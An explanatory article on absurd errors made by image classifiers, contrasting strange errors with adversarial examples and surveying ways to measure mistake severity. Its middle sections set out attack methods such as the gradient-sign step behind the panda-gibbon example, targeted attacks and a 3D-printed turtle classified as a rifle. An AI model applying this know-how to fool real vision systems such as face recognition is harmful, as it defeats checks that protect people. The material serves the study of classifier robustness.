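# Absurd errors of image classifiers and how they differ from adversarial examples

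## What is a radical misclassification?

An image classifier is a computer program that takes in a picture and names what it shows. Good classifiers are right nearly all the time, and most of their mistakes are easy to understand, such as labeling a photograph of one dog breed as a similar breed. Occasionally, however, they make a radical misclassification, which is a wrong label that would look absurd to a person who knew what the picture showed, whatever caused the mistake.

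A thought experiment by the philosopher of science Paul Humphreys illustrates the idea with a man instead of a machine. In the version that Rathkopf and Heinrichs give in *Learning to Live with Strange Error* (2023), a man called Roger labels pictures, and he nearly always answers "cube" when the picture shows a cube and something else when it does not. Anyone watching would conclude that he knows what a cube is. Then, on a rare occasion, he calls a cube a hippopotamus. Had he called it a box, the mistake would have seemed ordinary. Rathkopf and Heinrichs remark that if a real person made Roger's mistake, we would suspect a psychiatric disorder. Humphreys used the case to argue that a high rate of correct answers does not settle how far we are justified in believing their source.

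Humphreys never published the example. He gave it in an online lecture in 2020, as part of a series that ran from August to November. The notice from IIIT Hyderabad, one of the institutes involved, *Lecture Series on Evidence, Models and Explanation*, lists him among the key speakers. According to Rathkopf and Heinrichs, he had also written a mature draft of a paper to go with the talk but was not quite ready to share it. He died on 9 August 2022, according to his department's memorial page at the University of Virginia, *Paul Humphreys (2022)*, and the paper remained unpublished.

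Readers therefore know the argument mainly through two reports. One is by Rathkopf and Heinrichs, who had discussed it with Humphreys. The other is by Durán, who quotes the recording with time stamps in *In defense of reliabilist epistemology of algorithms* (2025). The two papers cite the recording under different titles but appear to describe the same talk. Durán also reports Humphreys's term "statistically insignificant but serious error", or SIS-Error, for an egregious mistake that is too rare to change the error rate. His example is a forensic program that identifies the wrong suspect from a face. That error is grave, but mistaking one human face for another does not look absurd, so an SIS-Error need not be a radical misclassification.

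### From picture to label

A digital picture is a grid of numbers. A picture of 224 by 224 pixels, a common input size, has three colour values per pixel, or about 150,000 numbers in total. The classifiers that Humphreys discussed are convolutional neural networks, which pass these numbers through many layers of simple arithmetic. Each layer slides small filters across the grid it receives, so that early layers respond to edges and patches of colour and later ones to larger arrangements. The network then outputs a short list of scores, one for each label.

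The designers choose a fixed list of labels, called the label set, before training, and the network can output only labels from that list. If the label set contains only "cube", "box" and "hippopotamus", the network will give a picture of a teapot one of those three labels.

A score can be any number, positive or negative, so the usual last step turns the scores into probabilities. The function that does this is called softmax. If $z_i$ is the score for label $i$, and there are $K$ labels in the set, the probability for label $i$ is

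$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{e^{z_1} + e^{z_2} + \dots + e^{z_K}}$$

where $e$ is the constant 2.718... Suppose the scores for "cube", "box" and "hippopotamus" are 2, 1 and 0. Raising $e$ to each of them gives 7.39, 2.72 and 1, which add up to 11.11. Dividing each by that total yields about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The classifier returns the label with the highest probability, here "cube", and that probability, 0.67, is its confidence.

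Softmax confidence reflects how far one label's score is ahead of the rest. If "hippopotamus" had a score of 5 and the other two labels had 0, its probability would be about 0.99, whether the picture showed a hippopotamus or a cube. A confidence of 0.67 does not mean that the classifier is right 67 times in 100 when it reports that value. To find out how often it is right, somebody has to collect many such answers and count the correct ones.

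The softmax formula also does not use the meanings of the labels. "Box" and "hippopotamus" are positions in a list. A person unsure about a cube will hesitate between a cube and things that resemble cubes, but softmax has no term for resemblance, so any information about which classes resemble each other must already be in the scores.

The scores depend on the network's weights, the adjustable numbers in its arithmetic. Training sets these weights. The designers assemble a large collection of images, each with a correct label called the ground truth. People normally supply this label, and it does not depend on the classifier's output. For each image, a program compares the network's probabilities with the ground truth, computes a penalty, and shifts the weights slightly in the direction that would have reduced the penalty. It repeats this over the whole collection many times.

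The standard training penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the correct label. If the network gives "cube" a probability of 0.67 for a picture of a cube, the penalty is 0.40. If it gives "cube" only 0.09, the penalty is 2.41, whether the leading 0.67 went to "box" or to "hippopotamus". *Not all Failure Modes are Created Equal* (2020), a paper on training classifiers to make mistakes that people find easier to understand, criticizes the usual training objectives for weighing all misclassifications equally.

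Accuracy, the usual measure of a trained classifier, does not distinguish between kinds of error. It is the share of test images for which the classifier's label matches the ground truth. Suppose two classifiers each label a thousand test images and get ten wrong. The first confuses similar dog breeds all ten times, while the second does so nine times and labels a cube a hippopotamus once. Both have an accuracy of 99 per cent. Rathkopf and Heinrichs call any summary of this kind a quantitative error profile, meaning that it counts errors without describing them.

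### Strange errors

Rathkopf and Heinrichs call the mistakes that such a summary hides "strange errors". They define a strange error by two properties. The first, subtlety, is that the error results from something in the input that people either do not notice or regard as irrelevant to the task. The second, radicality, is that the label "would strike humans as radically incorrect, if they knew the ground truth".

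Subtlety concerns the trigger, the feature of the image that causes the network's error. The trigger can be invisible, as when a few thousand pixel values differ by amounts too small for the eye to detect. It can also be visible but seem irrelevant. Durán recounts a well-known case in which a classifier that had to tell huskies from wolves relied on the snow in the background. Anyone could see the snow, but most people would not expect it to make the classifier label a husky as a wolf.

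The husky error has only one of the two properties. Its trigger is subtle in the sense of the definition, but "wolf" is a sensible wrong answer for a picture of a husky, and people give it too. An error can also have only the other property. Suppose a photograph of a cube is so overexposed that hardly anything is left but a grey smear, and the classifier returns "hippopotamus". The label is absurd to anyone who knows that the camera was pointing at a cube, but the cause of the error is obvious and plainly relevant, since nobody could label that picture with confidence.

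"Radical misclassification" therefore covers every absurd label, including the one for the overexposed cube, while "strange error" covers only absurd labels whose trigger is also subtle. Roger's hippopotamus is a radical misclassification. It is also a strange error if nothing in the picture he was looking at would have given the rest of us a reason to hesitate.

In their definition, Rathkopf and Heinrichs write that strange errors result from "perturbations" to the input, which suggests that something altered an original image. But their examples include unaltered photographs that a standard network gets radically wrong. The definition works better if "perturbation" means any feature of the image on which the wrong label depends. On this reading, the feature need not have been put there on purpose. This is one way strange errors differ from adversarial examples, which people deliberately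 design to make a model err.

The closing clause, "if they knew the ground truth", matters because a label is absurd only in relation to what the image shows. "Hippopotamus" is a good answer for many photographs, but an absurd one for a picture of a cube. Someone looking at the picture will see the mismatch at once, but someone who has only the output, such as a list of ten thousand file names and their labels, will not notice it.

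Rathkopf and Heinrichs offer a medical example in which the same thing could happen with more at stake. They imagine a system trained on imaging data to recognise hundreds of neurological problems. A patient has a brain tumour, but the system returns "meningitis" because of some inscrutable pattern in the data. Meningitis is a plausible diagnosis, and the doctor consulted the system because the ground truth is not yet known, so the doctor has no basis for finding the answer strange. People can spot absurd errors when they could have labelled the image unaided, but classifiers are often most useful for images that people cannot label themselves.

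### Room for an absurd answer

The tumour example depends on having hundreds of possible diagnoses. Much medical software only reports whether a patient has one particular disease. For any given patient, such a system can be wrong only by returning the other answer, which is a mistake doctors also make. Rathkopf and Heinrichs doubt that this kind of error can be radical at all. They think radical errors can occur only when there are many possible labels.

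A classifier with $K$ labels can be wrong about each image in $K - 1$ ways: one if it has two labels, and 999 if it has a thousand. The 999 wrong labels for a hippopotamus may well include "elephant", which Rathkopf and Heinrichs give as an example of a close neighbour, and will include many things that are nothing like a hippopotamus. A radical error assigns one of these dissimilar labels, where an ordinary error would assign a close neighbour.

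An absurd error requires a label set that contains very different things. Large general-purpose sets nearly always do, but size is not quite the right condition. A set of 120 dog breeds is fairly large, and the worst error it permits is mistaking one breed for another. If the only labels are "cube" and "hippopotamus", classifying a cube as a hippopotamus still looks absurd. The classifier had no better wrong answer available in that case, so the error tells us little about how it groups things. This probably explains why Rathkopf and Heinrichs state the condition in terms of size, since they think of radicality in terms of which label ought to come second. The error still counts as radical by their own definition, however.

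Neither paper on Humphreys's lecture specifies how distant a wrong label must be from the right one to count as a radical error. Durán observes that Humphreys gave no indication of how to tell an SIS-Error from a lesser one, and for simplicity he assumes that the relevant community can recognise the serious cases. Something similar must hold for radical errors, but the judgement depends on the community. A dog breeder may find it ridiculous to confuse two terriers that most people could not tell apart. Whether "meningitis" is a radical error for a brain tumour, or only a bad one, is a question for neurologists, and the phrase "would strike humans" does not specify which humans. *Not all Failure Modes are Created Equal* avoids a sharp line by placing misclassifications on a scale from explicable to egregious, which seems more realistic. The cube and the hippopotamus lie at the egregious end,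 the two terriers lie at the explicable end, and many errors lie in between.

That paper also separates how absurd an error looks from how much it matters. According to the paper, labelling a kangaroo as a boy may seem inexplicable when one considers the label without the task. But the error can be reasonable for some tasks. If the classifier only has to tell a car when to brake, the mistake does no harm, because the car should brake for either one. Confusing two similar-looking mushrooms, on the other hand, is an ordinary error, but it can kill the person who eats the wrong one.

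## How does it differ from an adversarial example?

Adversarial examples are made deliberately, whereas a radical misclassification can happen without any tampering. Some adversarial examples produce absurd labels, so the two overlap. How much they overlap depends on the definition of "adversarial example", and researchers have used at least two.

### Two definitions

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, introduced the term. They took pictures that a network labelled correctly and searched for the smallest change that would make it return some other label of their choice. Let $x$ be the picture, written as a list of $m$ numbers between 0 and 1. Let $r$ be the change, $f$ the classifier and $l$ the chosen label. The problem is then to

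$$\text{minimise } \|r\|_2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad f(x+r)=l \quad \text{and} \quad x+r \in [0,1]^m$$

Here $\|r\|_2$ is the size of the change, the square root of the sum of the squared changes to the individual numbers. The last condition ensures the result is a valid picture. An exact solution is hard to compute, so the paper uses an approximation.

Szegedy and colleagues report that they could always make every network they studied misclassify an image with changes that people could hardly see. In one case, they altered randomly chosen photographs until the network labelled all of them "ostrich". Damage to the pictures does not explain these errors. When they added so much random noise to handwritten digits that people could barely read them, a network still got about half of them right, but it got none of the adversarial digits right, although the changes to those were far smaller.

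Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, kept using the term to mean an input with a small change chosen to do the most harm, and many researchers still do. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026), for example, defines an adversarial example as a natural-looking input made by a small, well-crafted change to a real one.

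Goodfellow later preferred a wider definition. In *Defense Against the Dark Arts* (2018), the written version of a lecture, he says that he coined the term while helping with the 2013 paper, and that the research community has no standard definition of it. He prefers to count any input that an attacker has "intentionally designed to cause the model to make a mistake", whether the attacker changed an existing input a little, a lot or not at all. Goodfellow gives the example of a photograph he took of an apple in a mesh bag, which a good vision model tagged only as "material". He argues that the picture counts because he went out of his way to find a setting that would fool the model.

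Goodfellow also explains that much research uses small changes because they make experiments easier. To count a classifier's mistakes on altered pictures, researchers need the correct label for each picture, and paying people to label them all is slow and expensive. If the change is small enough, researchers can assume that the original label still applies. *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* (Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues, 2018), which Goodfellow co-wrote, likewise calls it a common misunderstanding that adversarial examples must be imperceptible. It reproduces a conspicuous example, a printed patch that makes a classifier label the scene around it "toaster".

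Rathkopf and Heinrichs write that adversarial examples, like strange errors, are subtle, but that they need not be radical and that someone must have engineered them. On the wider definition, adversarial examples need not be subtle, since an attacker can use a trigger that everyone notices and considers relevant. The other two claims hold on both definitions.

An adversarial example also differs in that it need not cause an error. Goodfellow points out that the attacker may fail, and that if every adversarial example caused an error, it would make no sense to measure a model's error rate on them, because the rate would always be 100 per cent.

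### The panda and the gibbon

The best-known adversarial example is a photograph of a panda that a network labelled "gibbon". Goodfellow and colleagues made it with a method that needs only one step. They added to the picture the change

$$\eta = \epsilon \,\operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_x J(\theta, x, y)\big)$$

In this formula, $J$ is the training penalty, $\theta$ the network's weights, $x$ the picture and $y$ its correct label. The gradient $\nabla_x J$ holds one number for each colour value in the picture: the rate at which the penalty changes as that value increases. The sign function reduces each number to plus or minus one, and multiplying by $\epsilon$ sets the size of the step.

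Every colour value therefore moves by the same small amount, in whichever direction increases the penalty. With $\epsilon = 0.007$, the setting used for the panda, a value of 0.500 becomes 0.507 or 0.493. According to Goodfellow and colleagues, this step corresponds to the smallest bit of an 8-bit image. The attack changes only the picture, not the weights, which training adjusts to reduce the penalty.

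Rathkopf and Heinrichs call the panda perhaps the most famous of the "very strange classification errors" that attacks can cause, and note that the network gave "gibbon" a probability of 99 per cent. It is doubtful, however, that the label is radical, since pandas and gibbons are both furry mammals. Rathkopf and Heinrichs treat an elephant as a close neighbour of a hippopotamus, and a panda and a gibbon do not seem much further apart. On the other hand, an adult would not call a panda in a clear photograph an ape, whereas many adults would confuse two breeds of terrier.

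Mistaking a panda for a gibbon probably falls somewhere in the middle of the scale from explicable to egregious. The error is startling largely because the change to the image was invisible and the network's confidence was very high, neither of which depends on how different a gibbon is from a panda. If the network had returned "gibbon" for a blurred photograph of a panda, with 30 per cent confidence, few people would have remembered it.

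### When the attacker chooses the label

The formula contains only the correct label, "panda", so the attack pushes the picture away from that label without specifying "gibbon" or any other replacement. Researchers call this an untargeted attack. In a targeted attack, the attacker also chooses which wrong label the classifier should give. Goodfellow explains that this is useful in practice because an intruder who wants to get past a face recognition system has to pass for a particular person with access, rather than just anybody.

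To produce a particular wrong label, the attacker puts that label into the penalty in place of the correct one and changes the colour values in the direction that lowers the penalty. An attacker who knows the weights can calculate how each colour value affects the score of any label. For a photograph of bananas, the calculation is the same for "crocodile" as for "plantain". The target therefore doesn't have to resemble the object in the image, and the attacker can choose any label in the label set, however absurd. In *Are Deep Neural Networks Adequate Behavioural Models of Human Visual Perception?*, Wichmann and Geirhos (2023) changed each colour value in a photograph of bananas by at most 1 per cent of its range and got a standard network to label the bananas "baseball", "power drill" or "African crocodile".

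In *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017) took 1,000 photographs from ImageNet, a large image collection whose standard version has 1,000 labels, and randomly chose a wrong label as the target for each. Most labels chosen this way are unrelated to the picture. Their method optimises each altered picture for its average result over many simulated views, with different rotations, sizes and lighting, so that the error survives these variations. On average, the classifier gave an altered photograph its target label in 96.4 per cent of new simulated views.

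The same method works on solid objects. Athalye and colleagues 3D-printed a turtle with a surface pattern computed to make a classifier label it "rifle", a randomly chosen target, and photographed it from 100 viewpoints. The classifier labelled it "rifle" in 82 photographs, a kind of turtle in 2, and something else in 16. It labelled a baseball with the target "espresso" as espresso 59 times. *Fooling Neural Networks in the Physical World with 3D Adversarial Objects* (2017), the announcement by their research group, labsix, says the turtle is classified as a rifle "at every viewpoint", which is a stronger claim than the paper's count supports.

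The announcement also shows that an attack made without the averaging can be fragile. An ordinary targeted attack made a classifier label a picture of a tabby cat "guacamole", but when the team rotated the altered picture slightly, the classifier labelled it correctly again.

All these attackers knew the weights of the target network. An attacker who doesn't know them can prepare an image using their own network, then try it on the target. This often fools the target, but the target seldom returns the label the attacker chose. Ozbulak, Van Messem and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Adversarial Attacks on ImageNet*, studied which labels it returns instead.

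They used seven networks (five convolutional networks and two vision transformers, a newer type) and 19,025 ImageNet photographs that all seven labelled correctly. They altered the photographs with two common attacks. Projected gradient descent repeats the gradient-sign step many times and keeps every colour value within a fixed distance of the original, here 38/255, or about 15 per cent of the range. The other attack, by Carlini and Wagner, searches for a change that is small overall but still produces the wrong label. Together the attacks yielded 289,244 altered pictures that fooled a network other than the one used to prepare them.

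Ozbulak and colleagues then checked where the wrong label had ranked for the unaltered photograph. In 71.1 per cent of cases it had been among the top five. (The paper's text also gives a count of 215,717 pictures, which would make it nearer 75 per cent.) The correct label had ranked first in every case, so these wrong labels had ranked second to fifth. A label drawn at random from the 999 wrong ones would be in those four places about 0.4 per cent of the time.

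The wrong labels also tended to be close in meaning to the correct ones. ImageNet arranges its labels in a hierarchy, and 84.6 per cent of the altered pictures of canines, most of them dogs, received the label of another canine. The figure would be about 13 per cent if labels were drawn at random. About one in ten altered pictures of living things received a label from outside that branch of the hierarchy, and the same was true of artefacts. Ozbulak and colleagues conclude that many supposed adversarial successes are plausible misclassifications.

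These figures do not measure how many of the errors were radical. Labelling a beetle as a bear is a radical error, for instance, but both belong to the branch of living things, and a network's runner-up label for a clean photograph can also be absurd. The permitted change to the image was also large compared with the one that made a network label bananas as a crocodile. But it seems safe to say that when the attacker does not control the label, a large share of adversarial errors are ordinary, such as mistaking one dog breed for another.

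### Three independent properties

An error may or may not be radical, subtle, or induced by someone. These three properties can occur in any combination, which gives eight possibilities.

The first is the noise image. In 2014, Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune showed that deep networks will confidently label unrecognisable pictures as familiar objects. They made these "fooling images" with an elaborate search, but Goodfellow and colleagues found that plain random noise is often enough. They fed 10,000 samples of noise to a network trained on handwritten digits, and it gave some digit a probability above one half in 98 per cent of cases, with an average confidence of 93 per cent. A network trained on small photographs in ten classes behaved similarly. It labelled about half of its false alarms as frogs and none as aeroplanes.

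"Frog" is an absurd label for a picture of noise, so the error is radical. It is probably not subtle, because anyone can see that the picture is noise. That is a very good reason for being unable to label it, as with the overexposed cube in the previous section.

The second is the adversarial patch. Although the patch is conspicuous, the error it causes can still be subtle, because an error also counts as subtle if people notice the trigger but consider it irrelevant. A sticker next to a banana has no bearing on what the banana is. The case is not clear-cut, because the patch also has features that look toaster-like to people, as Elsayed and colleagues observe. Someone who sees it as a picture of a toaster will find the label "toaster" less absurd and the trigger less irrelevant.

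| | Induced | Accidental |
|---|---|---|
| **Radical and subtle** | A printed turtle labelled "rifle"; a cat labelled "guacamole"; a banana next to a patch labelled "toaster" | A clear, unaltered photograph with an absurd label |
| **Radical, not subtle** | Random noise labelled "frog" | An overexposed cube labelled "hippopotamus" |
| **Subtle, not radical** | A slightly altered picture of a dog labelled as another breed | A husky labelled "wolf" because of the snow |
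| **Neither radical nor subtle** | An apple in a mesh bag labelled "material" | A blurred picture of a dog labelled as a similar breed |

Strange errors are in the top row, and radical misclassifications are in the top two. Under Goodfellow's wider definition, adversarial examples can cause every error in the "induced" column. The older definition requires a small change, so it excludes the noise, the patch and the apple. The panda error is induced by a subtle change, and it belongs in the first or third row depending on how absurd one finds the label "gibbon".

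Whether an error is adversarial or accidental depends on what the person who produced the picture was trying to do, which the picture alone does not always show. Goodfellow photographed his apple to fool a model. If a shopper had taken the same photograph to show someone what was for sale, the same error would have been accidental. Errors on a collection such as ImageNet-A are also accidental. It consists of unaltered photographs selected because classifiers get them wrong, but the errors would have occurred without the selection.

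### Ambiguous pictures and visual illusions

Wichmann and Geirhos think that the broader use of the term "adversarial example" has caused confusion, especially in comparisons between networks and people. They use the strict definition, in which an adversarial example is a version of a correctly labelled picture that differs from the original by no more than some small $\epsilon$ and receives a wrong label. This definition excludes pictures that are merely hard, so they object to calling unaltered photographs "natural adversarial examples".

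Ambiguous pictures are not adversarial examples either. The famous duck-rabbit drawing can correctly be seen as either animal, but adversarial examples trouble researchers because they can be made from any picture, including a clear one. Visual illusions are also special cases. The Necker cube, a line drawing of a cube that seems to flip between two orientations, depends on one particular viewing angle. No known illusion offers a way to make any photograph look like any chosen object with a tiny change.

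Ambiguous pictures are also a poor source of radical errors, because it isn't absurd to say "duck" when the artist meant a rabbit.

Wichmann and Geirhos also conjecture that people have no adversarial examples. They believe that no change within the 1 per cent limit could make a person label the bananas "crocodile", and they invite others to prove them wrong. The experiment by Elsayed and colleagues comes closest to a counterexample. Thirty-eight people saw pictures for about 63 to 71 milliseconds, followed by a burst of visual noise, and chose between two labels, such as "cat" and "dog". The team had altered some of the pictures so that they fooled a range of networks, and these alterations influenced people's choices.

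Wichmann and Geirhos reply that the alterations were of intermediate size and that the conditions made mistakes likely anyway, since people were right only about three times in four on clean pictures. They add that the classes in each pair were related: cats with dogs, cabbage with broccoli, and spiders with snakes. A hurried person who mistakes a cat for a dog has made an ordinary error. Even if adversarial examples for people exist in some sense, this experiment gives no reason to think that they cause people to make radical errors.

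### Errors without a perturbation

The word "perturbation" fits the strict definition of an adversarial example, which always involves an original picture and an altered version. The first clause of the definition of strange error uses the same word but doesn't mention an original. Taken literally, that clause therefore excludes the unaltered photographs that Rathkopf and Heinrichs give as their example.

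One solution is to drop the clause. *The strangest error*, a blog post from the Stuttgart supercomputing centre HLRS, does this when it summarises a strange error as one that runs completely counter to human classification. This summary covers the photographs, but it leaves out subtlety as well as the perturbation, so the overexposed cube and the noise images also count as strange errors.

Another way is to read "perturbation" as any feature of the picture on which the wrong label depends, as the previous section suggested. This handles the photographs and the husky in the snow, but it also covers errors it should exclude. The work of Szegedy and colleagues indicates that a network's label for almost any picture depends on tiny patterns in the colour values, and there is little reason to think that this holds only for pictures the network gets right. An invisible change to the picture of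 the overexposed cube could presumably switch its label from "hippopotamus" to "cube". If so, the original error depended on a feature that nobody can see, and it would count as subtle even though the glare is obvious.

A negative wording avoids this. An error is subtle if it does not result from anything in the picture that people would notice and consider relevant to the task. The absurd label on the clear photograph counts as subtle because people find nothing wrong with the picture. The husky error also counts, because people notice the snow but consider it irrelevant. The errors on the overexposed cube, the apple and the noise image do not count, because of the glare, the bag and the lack of anything to recognise, respectively. Adversarial examples with small changes still count. The new wording does not require an original picture for comparison, and researchers can partly test it by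 showing people the picture without the network's label and checking whether they can easily name the object.

The clause could be about why the network was wrong at all or about why it chose a particular label. The glare explains why the network got the cube wrong, but not why it chose "hippopotamus" instead of "box". If the clause were about the choice of label, the overexposed cube would be a subtle error, and so would the noise labelled "frog". Nearly every radical error would then be subtle, because people can rarely point to anything in a picture that accounts for an absurd label. Radical and subtle remain distinct properties only if the clause is about why the network was wrong at all.

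## How can the absurdity of an error be measured?

How radical an error is depends on how far the wrong label is from the right one, so measuring it requires a distance between labels. A number for how far off the wrong label is is called mistake severity. Some researchers have taken distances from trees of categories and from experiments in which people compare objects. Others have judged errors one at a time by eye.

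### The lowest common ancestor

Most of this work uses WordNet, a database of English words that places each noun under a more general one. ImageNet's designers took their labels from WordNet, so every ImageNet label already has a place in its hierarchy. A small tree of the same kind could look like this:

- object
  - mammal
    - carnivore
      - cat
        - tabby cat
        - Persian cat
      - dog
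    - hippopotamus
  - box

The severity of an error is the height of the lowest point in the tree that has both the true and the predicted label beneath it, called their lowest common ancestor. Karthik, Prabhu and colleagues (2021), in *No Cost Likelihood Manipulation at Test Time for Making Better Mistakes*, define height as the number of steps from a point down to the furthest label below it. For a picture of a tabby cat, the possible errors score as follows.

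| Wrong label | Lowest common ancestor | Severity | Labels beneath the ancestor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persian cat | cat | 1 | 2 |
| dog | carnivore | 2 | 3 |
| hippopotamus | mammal | 3 | 4 |
| box | object | 4 | 5 |

The order seems right. Labelling the box a hippopotamus also scores 4, but so does every other wrong label for it, because this tree contains nothing else like a box.

An error with twice the severity is not simply twice as bad. Karthik and colleagues note that in a tree that splits in two at every point, each step up doubles the number of labels beneath. An ancestor at height 4 covers 16 labels, and one at height 8 covers 256.

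Height also depends on how finely somebody has divided the tree. Suppose we replace "dog" with a chain that runs from "dog" through "terrier" to "Norfolk terrier". The height of "carnivore" rises from 2 to 3, so mistaking the tabby for a dog becomes a worse error, although nothing about cats or dogs has changed. Shi, Gare and colleagues (2024), in *LCA-on-the-Line*, use a different formula:

$$D(y', y) = f(y) - f(N)$$

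Here $y$ is the true label, $y'$ the predicted one and $N$ their lowest common ancestor. The function $f$ is the information content of a point in the tree, which is higher for more specific categories. A common formula for it is the negative logarithm of the share of all labels beneath the point. With logarithms to base 2, the four errors in the table score 1, 1.58, 2 and 2.32. The extra steps between "dog" and "Norfolk terrier" do not affect these scores, although adding more breeds would.

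### Average severity and accuracy

Bertinetto, Mueller and colleagues (2019), in *Making Better Mistakes*, used the height of the common ancestor to compare well-known networks on ImageNet. The error rate had fallen sharply over the years, but the severity of the errors had hardly changed. They concluded that mistakes were "equally likely to be absurd or catastrophic when they do occur".

The organisers of the annual ImageNet competition also once ranked entries by severity, but they dropped the measure because it gave the same ranking as the plain error rate. The rankings probably matched because of how the organisers averaged severity. If a correct answer counts as severity 0 and the average covers all test images, the result equals the error rate multiplied by the mean severity of the errors. This product follows the error rate when the mean severity of errors barely differs between networks.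 In one experiment by Bertinetto and colleagues, on a part of ImageNet with 608 labels, a standard network misclassified 31.58 per cent of the images and its errors had a mean severity of 6.97, so the average over all images was 2.20.

An average over the errors alone has a different fault, which is that a network can improve its score by making additional mild mistakes, as Karthik and colleagues point out. Ten errors of severity 8 have a mean severity of 8. Adding ten errors of severity 2 lowers the mean to 5, although all the severe errors remain. According to Karthik and colleagues, these extra mild mistakes accounted for most of the apparent progress of two training methods designed to make mistakes milder.

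The number of severe mistakes is more informative about radical errors than either average. *Making Better Mistakes in CLIP-Based Zero-Shot Classification with Hierarchy-Aware Language Prompts* (2025) counts a mistake as high-severity if it scores more than half of the maximum. The paper studies CLIP, a model that matches pictures with written descriptions, and reports that one version labelled 76.61 per cent of ImageNet pictures correctly and made errors with a mean severity of 5.32. That mean could come from many middling errors or from a mixture of trivial and absurd ones.

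### Where the tree misleads

WordNet organizes words by meaning rather than by the appearance of the things they name. Bertinetto and colleagues acknowledge this but argue that such hierarchies still reflect visual relationships. They shuffled the positions in the hierarchies and trained networks with the shuffled versions. These networks had much worse severity scores than those trained with the real hierarchies, which suggests that the real ones contain some information about appearance.

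Distance in WordNet does not always match human judgement of how bad an error is. In *When does dough become a bagel?*, Vasudevan, Caine and colleagues (2022) compared experts' verdicts on a network's errors with distances in WordNet. Where the true and predicted labels had the same parent, the experts judged 80.9 per cent of the errors to be fine-grained, meaning confusions between two similar things. Where the nearest shared ancestor was three steps up, they still judged 54.3 per cent to be fine-grained. "Goblet" and "vase" are four steps from a shared ancestor, but the experts considered confusing them a fine-grained error.

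An error can also be mild in a tree of classes but seem absurd to people. Zoologists regard whales as the closest living relatives of the hippopotamus, so in a tree based strictly on descent, "whale" would be a milder error for a hippopotamus than "rhinoceros", though few people looking at the photograph would agree.

### Picking the odd one out

*Addressing Mistake Severity in Neural Networks with Semantic Knowledge* (2022) describes closeness in meaning as a "stand-in for human-assigned penalties". A more direct method is to ask people which things are alike. Hebart, Contier and colleagues (2023) used an online task to do this in *THINGS-data, a multimodal collection of large-scale datasets for investigating object representations*. A participant sees three pictures side by side, for example a cat, a hippopotamus and a box, and clicks on the odd one out. The instructions do not specify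 what makes an object odd. A participant who clicks on the box has in effect judged that the cat and the hippopotamus are more similar to each other than either is to the box.

Whether people judge two objects to be similar depends on the third object. In a similar experiment with pictures of materials, *Core dimensions of human material perception*, people judged chrome to be similar to moonstone when the alternative was paper, but not when it was tin. Researchers therefore combine trials with many different third objects. *From photos to sketches*, which also used the odd-one-out task, defines the similarity of two objects as the share of trials containing both in which people picked the third object as the odd one out. If a cat and a hippopotamus appear together in 50 trials and people pick the third object in 40 of them, the similarity is 0.8 and the distance is 1 − 0.8 = 0.2.

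The THINGS data contain 4.70 million such choices by 12,340 participants, covering 1,854 objects with one picture each. That is a small part of the roughly 1.06 billion possible triplets, and each pair of objects appeared together only about eight times on average. A share calculated from eight trials is too coarse to be much use, so Hebart and colleagues fitted a model to all the choices at once.

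The model describes each object by 66 numbers, none of them negative, which turned out to match recognisable properties such as being colourful or related to animals. To compare objects $i$ and $j$, one multiplies their numbers property by property and adds up the products. Call the result $s_{ij}$. The softmax function then gives the probability that people will reject a third object $k$:

$$P(k \text{ is the odd one out}) = \frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{e^{s_{ij}} + e^{s_{ik}} + e^{s_{jk}}}$$

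Suppose the sum is 3 for the cat and the hippopotamus, 1 for the cat and the box, and 0 for the hippopotamus and the box. The model predicts that about 84 per cent of people will reject the box. The similarity of the cat and the hippopotamus is the probability that people reject the third object, averaged over all possible third objects. Subtracting this average from 1 again gives a distance.

The model correctly predicted about 64 per cent of the choices that Hebart and colleagues had set aside for testing, compared with 33 per cent for guessing. People disagree so much in this task that even a perfect model of the average person would get only about 68 per cent.

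These distances avoid the whale problem, because participants don't need to know zoology. They are coarse, however. As *Disentangling objects' contextual associations from perceptual and conceptual attributes* explains, the objects in THINGS are everyday categories such as "dog" and "car", so the distance between two breeds of terrier is not available. This hardly matters for finding absurd errors. A greater drawback is that participants may pair two objects as similar because people use them together, even if nobody could mistake one for the other.

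### Judging errors one at a time

Vasudevan and colleagues reviewed all 676 mistakes that ViT-3B, a large vision transformer, appeared to make on about 20,000 ImageNet pictures. The five of them worked as a panel and could see each picture, the network's label and the labels that earlier reviewers had accepted or rejected. They also searched the web. In one case the network had answered "taxi" for a car with no obvious sign of being one. The panel identified the city from a bridge in the background, looked up what taxis look like there, and found that the network was right.

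After this review, 298 of the 676 turned out to be correct answers, unclear cases or faults in the ImageNet labels. The panel sorted the other 378 into four categories.

| Category | What happened | Example | Share of errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-grained | The network confused two similar things | A wall clock labelled "sundial" | 64.0% |
| Fine-grained, out of vocabulary | The picture shows something that has no ImageNet label, and the network chose a similar label | A chinchilla labelled "hamster" | 14.3% |
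| Spurious correlation | The surroundings suggested something that is not there | A desk with a monitor and a mouse labelled "desktop computer" | 13.8% |
| Non-prototypical | The object is an unusual specimen of its kind | A stove labelled "hamper" | 7.9% |

The panel rated severity separately. A mistake is major if a person who understands the labels would find it obviously wrong, and minor if they would probably find it wrong, but less obviously. Labelling some pieces of dough "jigsaw puzzle" was a major mistake, even though they were shaped a little like jigsaw pieces. Labelling a kuvasz as a Great Pyrenees, another large white dog breed, was a minor one.

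Such reviews take a lot of work, and a panel may judge the same error differently on another day. Peychev, Müller and colleagues (2024), in *Automated Classification of Model Errors on ImageNet*, therefore wrote a program to do the sorting. The program first discards errors that are really faults of the labels, either because two labels overlap in meaning or because the picture shows several things and the network named one that ImageNet's label leaves out. It then looks for an explanation of each remaining error, starting with the mildest:

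1. The error is fine-grained if both labels belong to the same group. Peychev and colleagues drew up 161 groups by hand, putting labels together if an untrained person could reasonably confuse them.
2. For objects without an ImageNet label, the program finds the ten training pictures most similar to the one in question. If any of them has a label from the same group as the network's answer, CLIP checks whether a word outside the label set fits the picture best.
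3. The program attributes an error to an unusual specimen if Vasudevan's panel had marked the picture as non-prototypical.
4. It assumes a spurious correlation if the true and predicted labels often occur together in other pictures.

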